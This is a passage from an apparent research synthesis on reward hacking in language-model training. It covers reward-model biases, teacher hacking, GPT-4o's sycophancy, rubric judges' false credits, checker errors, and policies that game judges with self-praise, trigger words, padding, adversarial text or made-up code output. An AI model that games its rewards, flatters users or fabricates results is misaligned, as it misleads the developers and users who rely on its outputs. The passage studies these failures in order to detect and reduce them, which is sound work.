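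To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then used each proxy to select from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak gold score this selection achieved. The table shows the share of the variation in these peaks that each formula explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. Reweighting is an idealised form of reinforcement learning that shifts probability towards high-scoring responses without training a policy.

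| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, because $\log M$ only doubles over the whole range. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. Either way, each additional comparison helps a developer less than the one before.

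The formula simplifies real training in several ways. It treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses that nobody compared. The fraction $p$ partly makes up for this by roughly representing how well the data carries over between prompts, but nobody has measured $p$, and the worked example's value of 0.01 is only illustrative. The formula also assumes that someone fixes all the pairs before seeing any rewards. Real gold scores are also not quite bell-shaped. On all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The experiments did not use human preferences or train a policy against the proxies.

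### Is a teacher a safer target?

Training can usually push a reward higher, since some text will score better than the current best. Distillation, however, has an end point, because a student can do no better than match its teacher exactly. This is part of the appeal of reverse KL, which Thinking Machines calls "unhackable", though only as measured by the teacher's probabilities.

But the teacher can be wrong. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, asked whether a student could move closer to its teacher while moving further from the real goal. They called this teacher hacking and built an experiment like Gao and colleagues', with three models:

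1. An oracle, a 3-billion-parameter model called Flan-T5-XL, defined the right behaviour.
2. The teacher, a smaller T5 model, learned from a limited set of the oracle's responses.
3. The student, another T5 model, began with the same kind of training and then learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities.

The researchers used the student's divergence from the teacher as the proxy and its divergence from the oracle as the true measure. They calculated both on prompts the student had not trained on. This distinguishes teacher hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would stop matching its teacher on new prompts.

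In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one summary for each of 200,000 news articles, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on this fixed set for 50 passes. The student kept getting closer to the teacher, but it got closer to the oracle only at first and then moved away. It did not move away from the oracle when either the teacher or the student wrote new responses throughout training, or during the first one to three passes through the fixed set. The problem is therefore mainly a danger for developers who reuse a small dataset many times.

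The amount of hacking depended on how varied the data was. Using a fifth of the articles, with five summaries of each to keep the number of responses constant, made the hacking worse. Keeping all the articles and collecting two or three summaries of each reduced it. Guha and colleagues saw no such harm from repeating questions, but they measured test accuracy rather than divergence from an oracle.

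Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of hacking that doesn't require an oracle. With new responses, the divergence from the teacher fell in a straight line against training time on a log-log plot. With the fixed set, it departed from that line around the time hacking began.

### Agreement on bad text

The 2025 experiments, which used small models and short outputs, suggested that training on text the student has just written would prevent teacher hacking. In 2026, work on long mathematical reasoning found another way for it to happen. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed a 1.7-billion-parameter student through on-policy distillation and found that the share of its responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

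The teacher's grades did little to discourage these loops, because the teacher predicts each token from the text the student has already written. After enough repetitions, another repetition is the most likely continuation for almost any language model. Sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between teacher and student by a factor of 63, and in one response the median divergence fell to 0.0004 per token. When the teacher continued a looping response, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases.

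A useless response can then count as close to the teacher. Suppose an ordinary solution of 1,000 tokens has an average divergence of 0.1 per token, or 100 in all. A response that accumulates 30 before it falls into a loop, then repeats itself for 20,000 tokens at 0.0004 each, adds only 8 more and totals 38. Low divergence still means that the text is likely under the teacher, as Thinking Machines said, but likely text isn't always good.

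The student may not be exploiting the teacher on purpose. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) traced one case to the token that ends a response. The teacher gave the student's usual end token almost no probability, so that token received a grade of −22.5. The student learned to avoid that token but didn't learn the teacher's way of ending a response, so its responses ran on and became repetitive.

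A grade that extreme also disturbs the model's predictions for the rest of the text, because the model uses the same weights for every token. In a sample of 200 positions, the end token alone accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on one another. Across several pairs of models, the probability of a sampled token moved in the direction of its grade only about half the time. When Zhang and colleagues updated the model on one position at a time, the probability nearly always moved in that direction.

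When the software averages the grades over a response, the student can also raise its average by changing the response's length. Suppose a wrong solution has 500 tokens and a total grade of −100, an average of −0.2. Adding 1,500 filler tokens with grades near zero raises the average to −0.05 without correcting the solution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, saw this in one pair of models, whose responses grew until they hit the length limit. In another pair, the student learned to write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and then stop. In both pairs, the average grade rose while accuracy fell, as happens when a reward model is overoptimised.

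Limiting extreme grades removes much of the trouble. Wang and colleagues found that either clipping them or compressing them on a logarithmic scale eliminated both shortcuts. Yu and colleagues replaced each strongly negative grade $a$ with

$$h(a) = 2\left(e^{a/2} - 1\right)$$

which barely changes small grades but never goes below −2. A grade of −0.5 becomes −0.44, and one of −22.5 becomes −2.0. They also trained the student directly on tokens that the teacher favoured and the student rarely wrote, and ignored positions where the models already agreed. Together these changes raised the student's accuracy in mathematics from 6.9% to about 20% and cut its average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

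Bounded grades can still be higher for wrong responses than for correct ones. In experiments that used clipping, Wang and colleagues compared the average grades of a student's correct and wrong responses. With the most capable of four teachers, the wrong responses had the higher average, and the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2%. A team can make this comparison before training, but only on problems it has an answer key for.

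## How do reward models and AI judges go wrong?

Reward models and AI judges both make mistakes, and the ones that matter most are those a policy can learn to trigger.

### What five reward models prefer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models. Four were recent and scored near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was an older one based on the DeBERTa model.

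To test whether length affected scores, the researchers gave each reward model grade-school math problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A model that tracked only correctness would score both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance at scoring the shorter correct version above the wrong answer, but it usually scored the padded version above it. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite problem and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

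The reward models also penalized hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, so training a policy on their scores would reward it for sounding certain.

To test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, the researchers kept only questions whose answers a reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. Ideally, a reward model would favor every correct suggestion and no wrong ones.

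| Reward model | Agreed with a correct suggestion | Agreed with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

The audit also found two biases that researchers had not previously described in reward models. The order of the answer options mattered, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. Rewards also correlated with how much a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, which would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in ranking. The correlation with resemblance is the weakest of the five findings, because some models may write better answers, and text that resembles theirs would then deserve a higher score.

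### Subtracting a bias

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the scores without retraining. A reward model first turns a response into a long list of internal numbers, $h$, and then computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged $h$ over long correct answers and over short correct answers, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that roughly represents length, which they could then remove:

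$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, nothing of $h$ remains along that direction.

The method reduced the biases towards length and certainty, and for three of the five models it also reduced the effect of answer order. On a broad benchmark, the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing all three biases together lowered the five models' average accuracy on that benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The benefit was also small, at least in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% when the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers.

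The right strength differs between models. The researchers measured how well a reward model's preference for high or low stated confidence correlated with whether the answer was correct. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

The correction did not work well for sycophancy. A reward model should favour agreement when the user is right, but it seems to represent agreement with much the same direction when the user is wrong. Reducing agreement with users who were wrong therefore reduced agreement with users who were right, or did other damage. A preference for a model's style is probably also too mixed up with content for one direction to capture.

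### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. These included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

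A weighted sum shows how this can happen without any signal changing. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.2. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.1.

The model did well on the usual tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. The users' approval was therefore poor evidence that nothing was wrong. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day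 it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when trial results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and offer some updates to volunteers first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

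### When a judge misreads the rubric

A rubric should leave less room for flattery, because the judge scores a response on specific criteria instead of how much it likes the response overall. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same responses but never supplied the reward.

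Every 25 steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated how many of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

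Some of the rise may occur because real improvements become rare, so false credits make up a larger share of new credits even if the judge errs no more often. But continued training with the weak judge also hurt performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. The model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same growth in false credits under the weak judge.

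Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 false credits and found three recurring failures that were about equally common. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | Share | Criterion | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to take the tablets with food and to avoid alcohol | "Take the tablets with food." |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that antibiotics do not work against viruses | "You have a cold, so you don't need antibiotics." |
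| Matching the topic and not the claim | 29.4% | States that the vaccine protects for ten years | "The vaccine gives lasting protection." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help with partial credit, though the study did not test this.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

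Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three judges compare medical answers from the original model with answers from the model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
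|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more false claims.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain why. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something bad. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong, misleading or bloated, so a policy can keep gaining points by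 adding material.

The 78.4% figure partly reflects the judges' instructions. The researchers told them to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one, which favours the original model. Still, all three judges found more factual errors after training, and a developer of medical models would surely also prefer the shorter, accurate answer. The evidence on presence criteria is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

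The judge's quality still mattered. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. (This comparison used a single rater, so the second figure differs slightly from the table.) In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. A better judge therefore fixes only part of the problem, and the developer has to fix the rest in the rubric.

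### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three expensive models is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in how much the policy's behaviour changes when it can read the rubric. They put the rubric $C$ in the prompt, sampled responses, and compared the probability the policy gave each response with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)}$$

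Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. If the policy gives a response an average log-probability of −0.8 per token without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap nearer zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, this gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving in mid-training, while the training judge's score was still rising near the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

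The signal can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

### How soon does a policy find a bias?

Ordinary AI judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a single known bias in each run. A normal judge scored the response, and a second judge added 0.5 if it found one chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the response itself. This let them track the normal score and the bonus separately.

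One study trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task. It defined the start of hacking as the point when the bonus had clearly pulled the total score away from the normal score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Planted preference | Onset, instruction-following | Odds ratio | Onset, medical questions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | step 460 | 0.57 |
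| Format | step 301 | 0.86 | never | not given |
| Certain words | step 116 | 1.09 | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing phrases | never | not given | step 68 | 1.02 |

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines how to predict, before training starts, which weaknesses a policy will find. Its odds ratio measures how strongly a feature that earned a bonus was associated with successful responses during the first 60 steps. If the feature appeared in 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8)/(0.1/0.9), or 2.25. The policy generally found a bias sooner when this ratio was higher, probably because training on the task itself made the feature more common. The researchers suspect that the model hardly ever produced the feature by chance in the two cases where hacking never began. Six runs on one small model are too few to establish a reliable rule, but the same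 ordering held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Once the model had discovered a feature, it seemed to exploit it faster if the feature was easy to write. When asked directly, the model produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format bias spread much more slowly.

Learning to exploit a bias made the model worse at following instructions. Its score on a separate instruction-following test started at 31.7%, rose to 33.3% after training without a planted bias, and fell to 23.7% after it learned to praise itself. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bias scored 8.5, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have chosen the wrong model.

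### Empty answers and fluent steps

Some judges accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi report work in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted lone symbols and stock opening phrases about 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6% of the time. Policies can learn to exploit these weaknesses on their own during training. In one training run, 94% of the responses became the same stock opening. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 steps.

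Process reward models, which score each reasoning step, can also go wrong. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two and found that rewording a solution without changing its meaning hardly affected their scores. But one model didn't penalise reasoning that belonged to a different question, and the other didn't penalise invented reasoning. The paper suggests that the scores depend mainly on how fluent the reasoning sounds and little on whether its logic holds.

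A policy trained against a process reward model, which scores each step of a response, can exploit weaknesses that tests on fixed text miss. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which such a policy lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, so that part of the gain had depended on wording. In a separate study, using step scores as the reward for whole responses cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71% to 31%. Using the process reward model only for groups in which every response had failed avoided this drop, and let the model learn from groups that would otherwise have taught it nothing.

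### Stronger judges and retrained judges

The simplest remedy is a better judge, which clearly helped in the rubric experiments, but training against a capable judge can also teach a policy to deceive capable judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and to label training data for smaller judges. Policies easily hacked the smaller judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the gold standard by learning to write adversarial text that fooled it and other judges. One reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, according to Gupta and Joshi.

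Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. Shared mistakes also weaken the evidence from any panel of models, including the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, though they found that its verdicts on individual criteria agreed reasonably well with those of human experts.

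A developer can also retrain a judge on the tricks that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which retraining cut the average number of wrong acceptances during training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. It also prevented all eight collapses that wrong acceptances had caused across two datasets. A new search still found short strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. The experiment used only one pairing of policy and judge.

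### Changing which criteria count

A policy trained with a fixed rubric optimizes for the same criteria throughout training. Rubric dropout, introduced by Yang and colleagues, instead removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. The judge still scores all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so GRPO can compare them fairly, and the method needs no extra judge calls.

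On average, dropout leaves the ranking of responses alone and only adds noise. If each criterion has a probability $f$ of being absent, a response's lead over its group has, before GRPO rescales it,

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the response is above the group's average on it. Take $f = 0.5$ and two responses that each lead by 4 points. If the lead comes from a single criterion, it becomes 2 on average with a standard deviation of 2. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the average is still 2 but the standard deviation is only 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as a proven explanation.

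The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model than the training judge, scored an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on separate tests.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

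Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, stopping at the best checkpoint without dropout would have scored 10 points higher than continuing to train with dropout. But the training judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to find that checkpoint. Dropout helped less or not at all in some settings with smaller models, and dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

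Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved results further in both subjects and at every model size. But giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below the 28.2 with no remedy.

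Dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric, so *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. Better source material should also help. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not.

### Auditing the training run

Developers can also look for hacking in the training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores but is not given the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones and guesses a shortcut the policy might be using. It then measures how common that shortcut is at different training steps and narrows down when it began.

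The agent detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its best version located the onset to within 20 steps of the true point on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, probably because a single self-praising answer looks harmless unless you see that nearly every answer late in the run does the same. General-purpose coding agents also caught all six but located the onset less accurately. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm.

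## How do automatic checkers go wrong?

Answer keys and test suites avoid most of the biases of AI judges, but they still reject some right responses (false negatives) and accept some wrong ones (false positives). In their October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi found that answer keys mostly produce false negatives, while test suites mostly produce false positives.

### Answer keys reject, test suites accept

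A program that compares answers needs a rule for every way of writing the same answer, and nobody can list them all. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on solutions from DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. They also rejected more right answers from strong models than from weak ones, because strong models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers recognise only 35% to 58% of right answers to general-science questions.

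*TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of the rejections were mistakes. The most common causes were differences in wording, where an answer contains words as well as numbers, and differences in formatting and notation.

A checker's error rate depends heavily on settings that few papers report. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, so any rejection was an error. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more, so checking against an answer key does produce some false positives.

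Test suites have the opposite problem, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on inputs that no test covers. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by up to 29%. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Adding tests may not fix this, since tests that a language model wrote to close such gaps rejected the correct fix 61.9% of the time. Even Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the intended problem.

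### How much random error can training tolerate?

Suppose a checker's mistakes are random, so that they depend only on whether a response is right. A right response then earns a point with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns it with probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between the two is the signal that remains:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

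A checker that rejects 14% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.85. Tossing a coin gives a $J$ of 0. A checker that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative $J$.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to GRPO in a simplified setting where each response is either good or bad. If $p$ is the probability of a bad response, it changes at the rate

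$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone sets the direction. Above zero, bad responses die out however noisy the checker is, and the errors only make this take longer. At zero, nothing moves the model systematically. Below zero, training drives it towards wrong answers.

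In one experiment, researchers randomly flipped test results while a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write Python. The model started at 12.8% accuracy and trained for 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
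| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The directions came out as predicted. But the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't confirm that they eventually would.

The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 also ended differently, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains at least part of this. At 12.8% accuracy, a checker that only makes false negatives accepts very few programs, so the rewards vary little and the division magnifies them. In large groups, the average advantage of a right program over a wrong one is then 1.56, compared with 0.68 for a checker that only makes false positives. In groups of eight, the figures are closer, at 0.75 and 0.60, because the checker that only makes false negatives accepts no programs in most groups. At high accuracy the effect reverses, and Rad and colleagues'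 formula predicts that bad responses eventually disappear faster when all the errors are false positives. Random false positives may therefore do more harm than false negatives only on problems that the model mostly fails.

Other experiments depart further from the theory. Gupta and Joshi cite a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the theory predicts that its $J$ of 0.4 would only slow training. A KL penalty also changes the prediction. The model then settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull toward its starting point. Random errors weaken the pull of the reward, so they lower the final accuracy however long training lasts.

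### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers tend to make the same mistake whenever a response has a particular feature, rather than erring at random, and a model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors using sums that a program can check exactly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one kind of error at a time in the checker and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

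| Checker's error | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
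| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The false negatives did little lasting harm to Qwen because the model could learn to avoid the rejected format. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector.

The false positives were worse, and their effects depended on the trigger word. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly, but its accuracy stopped rising because the training signal disappeared once nearly every response earned a point. A model that learned to write "python" also picked up habits associated with the word. It wrote code that was never run, then made up the output.

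Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have under a perfect checker. It is positive if such responses are right more often than the rest of their group. They repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word triggers, of which these four are typical:

| Trigger | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
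|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common trigger that occurs with wrong answers leads to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. A rarer trigger that occurs with wrong answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it. Triggers that occur with right answers become more common as those answers do, and they stall progress.

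How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" earned an undeserved point only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the model didn't use the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker, probably because doing the arithmetic earns more reward than such a trigger once the model gets more than half its sums right.

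An error rate measured before training doesn't show any of this. Egashira and colleagues took a checker that accepted nearly right answers and halved the range it accepted, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below it. The checker then accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the model's answers to one side.

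Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for this kind of failure. They assume a checker that never rejects a right response, so $J$ stays above zero as long as it rejects some wrong ones. The share $q$ of accepted responses that are wrong nevertheless grows whenever

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Moving the weights along $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ makes right responses, accepted errors and rejected responses more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if learning to prefer right responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right responses. The second is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves. If the wrong share grows fast enough, accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising.

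### Leaky tests in practice

Egashira and colleagues planted the errors they studied, and ordinary test suites may be less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports an experiment whose main predictions and thresholds were recorded before there was any data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks. The reward came from the tasks' original tests in one version, about three per task, and from about a hundred extra tests per task in the other.

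Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the true gap was very probably below 0.75. The reward was higher mostly because the original tests were easier. Throughout training, about 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, and this share didn't rise. When Zhang checked all 2,821 such programs, about 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests.

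The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, so training does not seem to have taught them anything new. A right program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same point, so the reward does not push the model from one toward the other. In about 12% of the groups with any passing program, however, every program that passed was wrong, so only wrong programs earned the point. But a wrong program that passes one task's tests does not help on the next task, whereas "python" worked on every sum.

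Two other model families showed the same pattern in their training rewards, and doubling the training to 800 steps didn't increase the share that was wrong. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A stronger model on longer tasks might find a gap common to many test suites.

### Why do random rewards help some models?

Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though a reward that ignores the response has a $J$ of zero and should teach the model nothing. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three explanations, which lead to different predictions.

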